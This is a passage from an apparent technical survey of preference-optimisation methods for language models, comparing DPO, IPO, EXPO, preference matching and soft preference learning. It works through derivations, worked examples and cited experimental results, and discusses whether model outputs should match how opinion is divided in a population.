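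DPO's derivation assumes that training can reach any policy. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out that once early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) restricts the policy, the best policy for the DPO loss may no longer be the best for the RLHF objective. They added the same penalty to both objectives in a test with three responses. The two solutions matched without the penalty and moved further apart as the penalty increased. So the regularisation that makes DPO usable also weakens the claim that it solves the RLHF problem. The same problem affects IPO, whose derivation makes the same assumption.

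### A loss that needs only single labels

One could optimise the IPO objective by estimating every response's average win probability and then running reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss as simple as DPO's. Write s(y) for the implicit reward and m(y, y') = s(y) − s(y') for the margin. Taking the ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities for two responses gives

m(y, y') = p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y' ≻ μ)

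for every pair. A policy that satisfies all these equations minimises

E_{y,y'∼μ}[ ( m(y, y') − p*(y ≻ μ) + p*(y' ≻ μ) )² ]

The minimum is unique if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits (its log-probabilities before normalisation), and it is flat only along the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

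This loss still contains averages that nobody observes. The next step replaces the whole target with a label I, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise. For an individual pair, the label's mean is p*(y ≻ y') rather than the difference of averages it replaces, but these errors cancel over the whole dataset because both responses come from the same distribution.

To see this, expand the square. The term m² is the same in both versions, and the squared target doesn't depend on the policy, so only the product of margin and target matters. Write p_y for p*(y ≻ μ). Given y, the average label over rivals is p_y, so E[s(y) · I] = E[s(y) · p_y]. Given y', the average label is 1 − p_{y'}, so E[s(y') · I] = E[s(y') · (1 − p_{y'})]. Since y and y' have the same distribution, subtracting gives

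E[m · I] = E[ s(y) · (2p_y − 1) ]

For the original target, multiplying out E[ (s(y) − s(y')) · (p_y − p_{y'}) ] gives 2E[s(y) · p_y] − 2E[s(y)] · E[p_y]. The average of p_y is ½, because every win is matched by a loss, so this also equals E[ s(y) · (2p_y − 1) ]. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

Each label can also serve twice, as a 1 for the winner against the loser and as a 0 for the loser against the winner, which reduces the variance. The average of (m − 1)² and m² is (m − ½)² plus a constant, which leaves

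L_IPO(π) = E[ ( m(y_w, y_l) − ½ )² ]

Most papers divide the margin by β and write the target as 1/(2β), which only rescales the loss. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that the minimisers of this loss are the maximisers of the regularised preference objective, and extends the result to training that balances a benefit against a cost.

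With 100 labels on the goldfish poems, 80 of them for A, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.3. Each label for A is then 0.2 short of its target and each label for B is 0.8 short, so the total pull is 16 in each direction. DPO also balanced at 16 in each direction, but at a margin of 1.39.

The cancellation fails if the two responses come from different distributions, for example when a large model writes one and a small model writes the other. IPO then finds the scores whose differences give the least-squares fit to p* − ½ on the pairs in the dataset, and these scores are not necessarily average win probabilities.

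### Two and three responses

Azar and colleagues' simplest test case has two responses, y1 and y2, and a population that always prefers y1. The reference policy and μ each produce the two responses equally often. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, y1 has an average win probability of ¾ and y2 of ¼. The IPO policy therefore produces y1 with probability σ(0.5/β), while the DPO policy always produces y1. The next table adds the case in which 80% of the population prefers y1.

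| β | DPO, 80% prefer y1 | DPO, all prefer y1 | IPO, 80% prefer y1 | IPO, all prefer y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95% | 99% |

If the true share preferring y1 is 80% but the few labels collected all favour it, the error at β = 1 moves the DPO policy from 80% to 100% and the IPO policy only from 57% to 62%. Part of this difference comes from scale. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, so IPO at a given β moves the policy about as far as DPO at four times that β. When opinion is unanimous, no rescaling of β removes the difference. IPO also comes close to certainty when β is small, so it limits overfitting only with a sensible choice of β.

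The paper's other experiments used no language model, only three or four responses with one trainable logit each. Azar and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of nine labels drawn with replacement, and repeated each setting ten times. The first dataset compared each pair of three responses once, with y_a beating y_b and y_c, and y_b beating y_c. DPO put all its probability on y_a at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. This matches the exact solution, in which the IPO margin between neighbours in the order is ⅓, so with a uniform reference the policy writes y_a 45% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1.

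The next experiment concerns a response that never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common problem in practice, because annotators see most responses only once, if at all. They report that DPO drove the probability of such a response to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it gradually as β fell. Their argument about losing responses is sound, but the dataset printed in the paper doesn't demonstrate it. That dataset contains only two labels, y_a over y_b and y_b over y_a. The two labels cancel and neither loss changes the logit of y_c, which never appears, so both methods should stay at the reference policy. Adding a third label in which y_c loses to y_b would produce the behaviour they describe. DPO would then eliminate y_c, while IPO would leave it with a probability of 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1.

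### A discrepancy in the four-response example

The last experiment uses the four responses from the earlier discussion of sampling. Response y1 beats y2 99% of the time but usually loses to y3 and y4, while y4 usually beats each of the other three. The first three also form a cycle, since y2 beats y3 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO chose y4 and DPO chose y1. They attribute DPO's choice to y1's 99% win rate over y2.

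An exact DPO optimum would also choose y4. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average implied win probability equals its actual average win probability. The implied average is the same increasing function of the reward for all four responses, so the response with the highest average win probability gets the highest reward. The table gives the exact solutions for uniform sampling and a uniform reference policy.

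| Response | Average win probability | Average log-odds | DPO reward (y1 set to 0) | DPO policy, β = 0.1 | IPO policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.4975 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02% | 12% |
| y2 | 0.3775 | −1.15 | −0.52 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| y3 | 0.4375 | −0.27 | −0.26 | under 0.01% | 6% |
| y4 | 0.6875 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 99.98% | 78% |

The explanation about the 99% win fits the log-odds version of ΨPO better than it fits DPO. Averaging log-odds lets one overwhelming victory outweigh several defeats, but y1 would have to beat y2 more than 99.6% of the time, rather than 99%, to overtake y4. Under DPO, y1 could not overtake y4 even if it beat y2 every time.

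Neither stopping too early nor a non-uniform μ would have produced the reported result. Every label has the same weight at the start of training, so the strongest push goes to y4, the response with the most wins. A non-uniform μ can put y1 first, but it does so under both methods.

DPO and IPO could choose different responses if some pairs were compared more often than others. If y1 and y2 were compared more than about 22 times as often as any other pair, DPO would choose y1, while IPO would still narrowly choose y4. Azar and colleagues mention no such imbalance.

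The two methods may also have had different information. For the three-response experiments, the paper refers to the DPO loss on sampled labels but to the IPO loss written with average win probabilities. If the four-response experiment did the same with a small, fixed set of labels, an unlucky sample could have misled DPO but not IPO. With one label per pair, y1 wins all three of its comparisons about 6% of the time, and IPO trained on those labels would choose y1 too. Azar and colleagues don't report how many labels they used or how often each pair occurred, so we can only guess at the cause. The example still illustrates how much more DPO concentrates its output than IPO at the same β, but it is not good evidence that the methods choose different winners.

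### What an IPO policy recovers

IPO's margin is a difference in average win probability. With only two responses, that difference is p* − ½ whatever μ is, so adding ½ to the margin recovers p* exactly. (Passing the margin through the logistic function, as one would for DPO, gives 0.57 for the goldfish poems instead of 0.8.)

With three or more responses, this no longer works in general. Take again the population in which 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. Under uniform sampling, the average win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Adding ½ to the margins between them gives 0.7 for A over B and 0.9 for A over C, but both should be 0.8. The method is exact only if each response can be given a score such that p* − ½ equals the difference in scores for every pair.

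IPO's margin between two responses also depends on which other responses are sampled from μ, even in a population that fits the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 94% prefer A to C. IPO's margin between A and B is 0.25 under uniform sampling, but it falls to 0.16 if nine in ten sampled responses are C and rises to 0.28 if one in ten is. DPO's margin is 1.39 in all three cases, which gives the correct probability of 0.8 that A is preferred to B. IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, but DPO recovers more about the population's preferences when that assumption is true.

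Average win probability can also rank a response below one that it beats. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, B averages 0.66 and A only 0.51, so IPO favours B over A relative to the reference policy, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution prevents such failures in every population. If one response beats all the others in a given population, some sampling distribution ranks it first, but choosing that distribution requires some knowledge of the population's preferences. These failures cannot occur under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z with a probability at least as high as either of those. The Bradley–Terry model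 satisfies this condition.

With a single label per pair, training may not recover even the average win probability. If each response appears in only one comparison, a flexible policy can give every winner a margin of exactly ½ and bring the loss to zero. A response that 51% prefer and that won its only comparison then gets the same margin as one that everyone prefers. Zero loss also doesn't guarantee that the policy makes the winner more probable than the loser. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that the loser stays more probable if the reference policy makes it more than exp(1/(2β)) times as probable as the winner. If the reference policy produces A 10% of the time and B 90%, β must be below 0.23 for a perfectly fitted label favouring A to make A the more probable response.

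### Does the penalty really hold?

The IPO loss, like the DPO loss, constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so it leaves the policy undetermined on responses outside the dataset. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, correctly argue that the KL penalty therefore fails in IPO as it does in DPO. They propose adding a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the data used to train the reference model.

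Zhang and Ranganath similarly distinguish the IPO objective from the IPO loss. They argue that ΨPO optimises win rate but that the offline loss does not, because a policy can improve its margins on recorded pairs while shifting probability towards worse responses elsewhere. In their experiments, though, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggested, because they were hard to train. The success of the optimisation predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

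Repeated training weakens the bound in another way. IPO limits how far the odds can move in one round, but if each new policy becomes the next reference, the changes add up. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity, a policy trained this way eventually produces only the top response. When preferences form a cycle, it can oscillate without settling. They also simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences constructed from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, with 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 non-transitive ones. Refreshing the reference more fully, or combining a smaller penalty with more sampling from the current policy, increased concentration in the transitive cases and oscillation in the non-transitive ones. Keeping a fixed policy as part of the reference and sampling some responses from sources other than the current policy made training more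 stable. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relates online IPO to a game between policies, which is a different target from the fixed-opponent win rate considered here.

### Explicit preference optimisation

Hu, He and Wipf accept that IPO handles unanimous labels better than DPO. As β grows, IPO returns to the reference policy even when every p̂ is 0 or 1, and exact DPO does not. They object that when β is small, both methods end up producing only one response. If a population is split 60–30–10 among three responses, no setting of β is guaranteed to reproduce those proportions.

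They also object that both losses change the reference policy's odds by the same factor whether or not it already matches the population's preferences. Suppose that on two different prompts 80% of people prefer A to B, and the reference policy writes A 80% of the time on the first prompt and 10% on the second. IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by 20 on both. The policy improves from 10% to 69% on the second prompt, but goes from 80% to 99% on the first, where it already matched the population. They prove that every loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO has this defect.

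Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, develop an alternative, EXPO, which drops the implicit reward. For a pair of responses, let q_π be the policy's probability of the winner divided by its total probability for the winner and loser, and let q_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. One version of the loss is

L_EXPO(π) = E[ ( q_π − λ · q_ref − (1 − λ) )² ], with λ between 0 and 1

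Averaged over many labels, this loss is smallest when the policy's share for one response y of the pair equals λ times the reference policy's share plus (1 − λ) · p*. With λ = 0.2, the first prompt in the example stays at 80% and the second moves to 66%. As λ falls to zero, both approach 80%. A second version combines a logarithmic loss on q_π with a separate KL penalty and has the same two limits.

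EXPO gives up some of IPO's generality. A policy whose pairwise shares all equal p* exists only if the population fits the Bradley–Terry model, so the guarantee fails for cyclic preferences. EXPO can also still go wrong when there are few labels. If every label on the second prompt happens to favour A, a policy trained with EXPO at λ = 0.2 produces A 82% of the time instead of 66%.

Hu, Kong and colleagues first tested the methods on three responses with target proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a penalty weight of 0.00001, DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response, while EXPO reached the target. They then trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers. After adjustment for answer length, EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons, DPO 16.7% and IPO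 13.3%. Without the adjustment, EXPO and DPO each won 14.6% and IPO won 11.2%.

IPO's main theoretical advantage is protection from overfitting, so its lower score suggests that overfitting was not what limited performance in this setting. The authors suggest that IPO may have struggled because the target in the usual form of the loss, 1/(2β), can be very large, and squared errors then produce large, unstable updates. Azar and colleagues' final version multiplies the loss by β, which keeps the initial gradient the same size at every β.

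## The case for matching output frequencies to preference shares

With β at 0.1, a model trained with DPO can imply exactly the right preference probability for the two goldfish poems and still almost never write the less popular one. Some researchers consider this a failure and want the model's output to reflect how opinion is divided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model should generate that opinion 70% of the time.

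Researchers call this distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents a range of views that people support, and from steerable pluralism, in which a model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. Only distributional pluralism concerns frequencies, so developers who pursue it must name the population they want to match and estimate its opinions from a sample. Where nearly everyone agrees, a matched model gives nearly the same answer every time.

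*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. A model that gives the minimum-wage answer 99% of the time almost never presents the views of the other 45%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching is also more stable. If opinion is almost evenly split and nothing restrains reward maximisation, the policy produces only the response that is slightly ahead. A tiny shift in opinion, or a slightly different sample of annotators, can then reverse the output completely, whereas a policy that matched preference shares would change only as much as the shares did.

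Matching would be absurd for questions of fact. As Rafailov and colleagues pointed out, a model should not assert a misconception half the time just because half of people believe it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method for matching, but recommends matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference.

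### How minority responses disappear

Slocum and colleagues restate the earlier relation between policy and preference for one response at a time. If there are two responses and a share p of people prefer y, the optimal policy under both RLHF and DPO is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Suppose 70% of people prefer y and the reference policy writes both responses equally often. At β = 1 the policy splits its output 70:30. At β = 0.1 the odds become (7/3)^10, and the minority response appears about once in 4,800 outputs. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 the odds exceed 10^36 to one. With more than two responses, the formula still holds if people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among many options. In that case, p is the share of people who rank the response first.

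Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. They trace it to the reference policy, whose odds carry over into the output even with a perfect reward model and β = 1. If the reference policy writes y' 99 times as often as y, and 70% of people prefer y, the trained policy writes y only 2.3% of the time, so it can virtually disregard a majority preference too. Using a different divergence in the penalty doesn't remove the bias.

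To see how common such lopsided reference policies are, they generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's joint probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect length is the cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks roughly exponentially with length. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, since a reference policy could express two opinions equally often overall and still make one particular text a million times as probable as another.

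*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward rather than to the KL penalty, which it says counteracts collapse. This is the better explanation for the sharpening at small β. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward maximisation without a penalty collapses completely, and a penalty with a small β is too weak to prevent that. Their own explanation accounts for the distortion that remains at β = 1.

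### The preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues look for a bonus R that depends only on a response's probability and would make the optimal policy proportional to exp(r). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's odds between two responses would then equal the population's odds, p*/(1 − p*).

For a single prompt, write π_i for the probability of response i and r_i for its reward. The policy maximises the sum of π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)), with the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, the derivative is the same for every response:

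r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R'(π_i) = constant

At the policy we want, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives an equation that R must satisfy whatever the probabilities are:

R(π) + π · R'(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant matters. C₁ adds the same amount to the score of every policy, and C₂/π, averaged over the policy, comes to C₂ times the number of responses. Only −log π is left, and its average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its output. The objective is therefore

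maximise over π: E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) − log π(y | x) ]

This expression equals a constant minus the KL divergence from π to the matched policy, so the matched policy is its only optimum. The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1, because a smaller weight exaggerates majorities and a larger one understates them.

Ordinary RLHF at β = 1 contains the same entropy bonus, but it also rewards the policy for texts that are probable under the reference policy, and this extra term causes the distortion. For the goldfish poems, preference matching produces poem A 80% of the time, compared with 31% under RLHF at β = 1. However, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that exact matching is impossible in a general game-theoretic framework whose payoff is a smooth function of the preference probability.

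### Making it work on real text

Without a reference policy, only the reward model keeps a language model from producing nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. Even if only one person in a million preferred any given piece of gibberish to a good answer, the model would be about 10^41 times as likely to produce gibberish as that answer. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained OPT-1.3B with plain preference matching. Its perplexity was 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds each token on average, and low values generally indicate natural text.

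Their remedy is to match preferences only among plausible responses. The objective uses the entropy bonus for responses whose probability under the reference policy is at or above a threshold. Below the threshold it uses the ordinary penalty, log(π/π_ref), which discourages improbable texts. They prove that the optimal policy still matches the Bradley–Terry odds among responses above the threshold, whatever the threshold is.

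They tested this conditional version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a public dataset of 112,000 training examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a fifth of the data for supervised fine-tuning, two fifths for the reward model and two fifths for PPO. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and computed the policy's probability of one as a share of the combined probability of the two. They then measured the KL divergence between this share and the reward model's preference probability, and averaged the results. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence was 29% lower with the conditional method than with ordinary RLHF (1.57 compared with 2.23). On OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, it was 41% lower (0.68 compared with 1.16).

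The 41% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Xiao and colleagues divided the learned reward by β before training, so at β = 0.1 the target is the reward model's odds raised to the tenth power, which turns a learned preference of 70% into 99.98%. At β = 1, where the target is the reward model's own probability, the divergence on OPT-1.3B fell by 24%, from 1.17 to 0.89. The match on Llama-2-7B also remained poor, with a divergence of 1.57. To score that on a single pair, a policy would have to be certain of a response that the reward model expects only 21% of people to prefer. A policy that gave both responses in an 80:20 pair equal probability would score 0.22.

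The outputs also did not become more diverse. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, measured entropy dropped from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method began as an entropy bonus. Average length rose from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. The theorem covers only whole responses, but the training code presumably applied the thresholds token by token, since they ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and a text of 100 tokens normally has a far smaller probability than that.

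A deeper difficulty is that the method counts texts rather than opinions. Suppose one opinion has three acceptable wordings, another has only one, and people like all four texts equally. A perfectly matched policy would express the first opinion 75% of the time. Ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable to this because the reference policy already divides an opinion's probability among its wordings.

### Separate weights for diversity and the reference policy

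Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but weaken its hold. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities: the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is high when the policy writes texts that the reference policy considers improbable, and the policy's own entropy H(π). RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

maximise over π: E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

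For two responses the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

The same substitution that produced DPO turns this into a loss on pairs, in which α multiplies the policy's log-ratio and β multiplies the reference policy's. The loss reduces to DPO when α equals β, and to Xiao and colleagues' original objective when α is 1 and β is 0. The table shows the results for the goldfish poems, where 80% of people prefer A and the reference policy writes A 10% of the time.

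| Method | Entropy weight α | Cross-entropy weight β | Policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| Soft preference learning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Soft preference learning | 1 | 0.1 | 76% |
| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Raising it flattens the distribution over them but keeps them in the same order of probability. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens the distribution for each token separately, and errors accumulate until the text becomes incoherent.

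Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with both methods on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, soft preference learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling, and in six it also beat DPO with more refined sampling rules.

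They then tested whether diversity helps with mathematics, where a model may make many attempts and needs only one correct answer. On hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 128 attempts contained a correct answer 58.3% of the time with soft preference learning, 54.1% with DPO at a raised temperature and 48.8% with plain DPO. On medium problems plain DPO did better, with 85.3% against 81.1%. When both methods used min-p sampling, which discards improbable tokens, DPO instead led on hard GSM8K problems, while soft preference learning led on the harder MATH dataset.

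These results support diversity more than proportionality. The best mathematical results came at α/β of 1.1 or 1.2. With β at 0.1 and a ratio of 1.2, a response preferred by 30% of people would appear only about once in 1,200 samples, if the reference policy gave both responses equal probability. Slocum and colleagues report that performance peaks between DPO and α = 1, and suggest label noise as one reason. Two raters in the helpfulness and harmlessness data disagree 37% of the time. If all of that disagreement were random error around a shared judgement, each rater would be wrong about 24% of the time, and a matched policy would write the worse response just as often. Exaggerating the majority preference would then correct these errors without suppressing a real minority preference.

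The most direct test of opinions used 60 statements from the Political Compass questionnaire, with 32 open-ended responses to each. A judge model rated how far each response agreed with the statement. At α/β = 2, these ratings varied more than under plain DPO and about as much as under DPO at temperature 1.4, where responses often broke down into fragments. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the spread of ratings with any survey, so we don't know whether it resembled the spread of opinion in a population.

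### Bounding group shares from pairwise data

The methods so far need the Plackett–Luce model to calculate the share of people who rank each response first, because pairwise probabilities alone do not determine these shares. Kim and colleagues assume only that each person has a complete ranking, and ask how much can still be inferred about the shares from pairwise data.

Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's worst pairwise result. If 60% prefer A to B but only 35% prefer A to C, at most 35% can have A as their favourite. Writing u_i for the worst result of response i, the proposed policy is

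π(y_i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

where M is the number of responses. With the two goldfish poems, the worst results are 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy matches opinion exactly. In the earlier population split between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, every pairwise probability is 0.5, so the policy writes each poem a third of the time. It overproduces B and gives A and C two thirds of the frequency they should have. Kim and colleagues prove that no method working from pairwise data can promise every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, which is two thirds when M is 3.

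Their policy satisfies four axioms, or formal requirements on how it responds to people's rankings:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one response above another, the policy writes it at least as often.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favourite receives at least a fixed positive fraction of the group's share. That fraction is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u_i, so developers can compute a guarantee from the data.
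- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share w that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite above (1 + w)/2, or 60% for a group of 20%.

RLHF without a KL penalty violates the last two, as does Nash learning, which implements a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Proportional alignment also conflicts with always writing the response that beats every rival by a majority, because other groups' favourites would then never appear. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the policy from proportional output towards the majority's choice.

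The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 pairwise comparisons drawn in each of 50 runs. At the fully proportional setting, the worst-served group's favourite appeared 49% as often as the group's share of the population warranted, and the policy won 60% of comparisons with films drawn at random. RLHF won 78%, but at least one group's favourite never appeared. When a group strategically misreported its preferences, its favourite's frequency rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 under a mildly sharpened version of the new policy.

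The results were much weaker with a language model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on simulated people's preferences among ten colours. The worst-served colour appeared at 9% of the frequency it was due, against almost nothing with DPO, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. Naming all ten colours equally often would have guaranteed at least 10%. They also trained on 52,000 general prompts with two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed in whether they wanted a friendly style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, against 38% with DPO. When they differed in the level of expertise they wanted, it got 14%, against 13% with DPO. In theory the method is exact for two groups, and alternating between their preferred styles would have given 62.5%. Kim and colleagues point to noise in the model that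 classified the responses. They call the experiments initial evidence that the method can scale, which overstates what these figures show.

### Which questions suit matching

Matching is easiest to defend when the user wants a simulated population, for instance to pilot a survey or forecast a vote. Pairwise comparisons are an indirect way to build one if survey results exist. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B directly on the share of respondents who chose each answer to 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. On held-out questions, the mean distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the sampling temperature alone reduced it only to 0.17. But a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, which is a reason to keep a simulator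 separate from a general assistant.

Matching, or something close to it, also suits creative work. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling from a mixture of policies that represent different tastes, so that repeated use doesn't keep producing the same few high-reward responses. Exact shares matter less here, because someone who asks for ten poems about goldfish will want variety but will hardly notice whether the less popular style makes up 20% or 30% of them.

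The argument is weaker when the user needs to know what people think. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, a decision that depends on whether customers split 90:10 or 20:80. A matched model that answers once with "the vegan dish" doesn't reveal the split. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that models should state probabilities in their answers instead of leaving users to infer them from output probabilities. The model would then tell the chain that about 90% of customers would choose the vegan dish, which is more useful than a sampled recommendation.

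Matching is hardest to justify on contested questions of value, because each user usually sees only one answer. If opinion splits 70:30 and the user is a random member of the population, a matched policy gives the answer that user prefers 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a policy that always sides with the majority does so 70% of the time. Matching makes the minority view publicly visible, but it shows that view to users at random, often to people who reject it. Halpern and colleagues list alternatives that avoid this randomness: presenting several views together, drafting a statement that most people could accept, or choosing a policy that fits the user's stated preferences. The case for matching is stronger when a response must take a single position, many people will read such responses, and the developer cares about the overall mix of views those readers see.

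## Which losses allow the preference probability to be read back

A developer may want to know how many people prefer each poem, even if they don't want the policy to write the poems in those proportions. With DPO or IPO, they can in principle use the trained policy's margin between the two goldfish poems to work out that 80% of people prefer A, though the two losses require different formulas. Other pairwise losses need their own formulas, and for some no formula works.

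### The best margin for a divided pair

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO, IPO and several other methods share one template. Each applies a function f to the margin of the winner over the loser and averages the result over the dataset. The choices of f come from older work on binary classification.

Consider a single pair, and let p be the share of labels that favour y over y'. If m is the margin of y over y', a label for y costs f(m) and a label for y' costs f(−m), so the expected loss is

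p · f(m) + (1 − p) · f(−m)

For a smooth f, the slope is zero at the minimum, where p · f'(m) = (1 − p) · f'(−m). Solving for p gives

p = f'(−m) / ( f'(m) + f'(−m) )

A loss's link function is the formula that turns a margin into an implied preference probability. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, worked out the general theory of when a loss on margins has such a link. The essential condition is that no margin is best for two different values of the true preference probability p. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) shows that strictly proper losses, under some additional assumptions, give probability estimates that converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate.

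The table applies the rule to the six losses that Tang and colleagues list.

| Loss | f(m) | Best margin, p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 | How to recover p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | σ(m) |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | σ(m) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.47 | σ(2m) |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − ½)² | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | m + ½ |
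| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | (m + 1)/2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | not possible |

The exponential loss preserves as much information as DPO's, but its best margins are half as large. At 80% support its best margin is 0.69, which DPO's link would convert to 67%. Two versions of the same loss can also need different links. Tang and colleagues write the IPO loss as (m − 1)², while Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write it as (m − ½)². The best margins are twice as large in the first version, so a margin of 0.3 means 65% support in the first and 80% in the second.

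The Savage loss has the same best margins as DPO's logistic loss, but it weights errors differently when a network can't fit every pair exactly. The logistic loss penalises a small error in probability about five times as heavily at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5, whereas the Savage loss penalises both equally. The Savage loss also isn't convex, and its gradient almost vanishes on labels that strongly contradict the policy. This protects against mislabelled pairs but also makes the policy's confident mistakes slow to correct.

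Zhou and colleagues let designers change the loss and the choice model separately, but their theorem allows the loss to treat the two possible labels differently. Preference training applies the same f whichever response wins, so choosing f fixes the link. Pairing the exponential loss with the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, would require an exponential penalty for one label and a linear penalty for the other.

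### Hinge losses and SLiC

The hinge loss falls at a constant rate until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. For any majority short of unanimity, the best margin is therefore exactly 1. A 51% majority and a 99% majority give the same margin, so we can recover only which side was larger from the policy.

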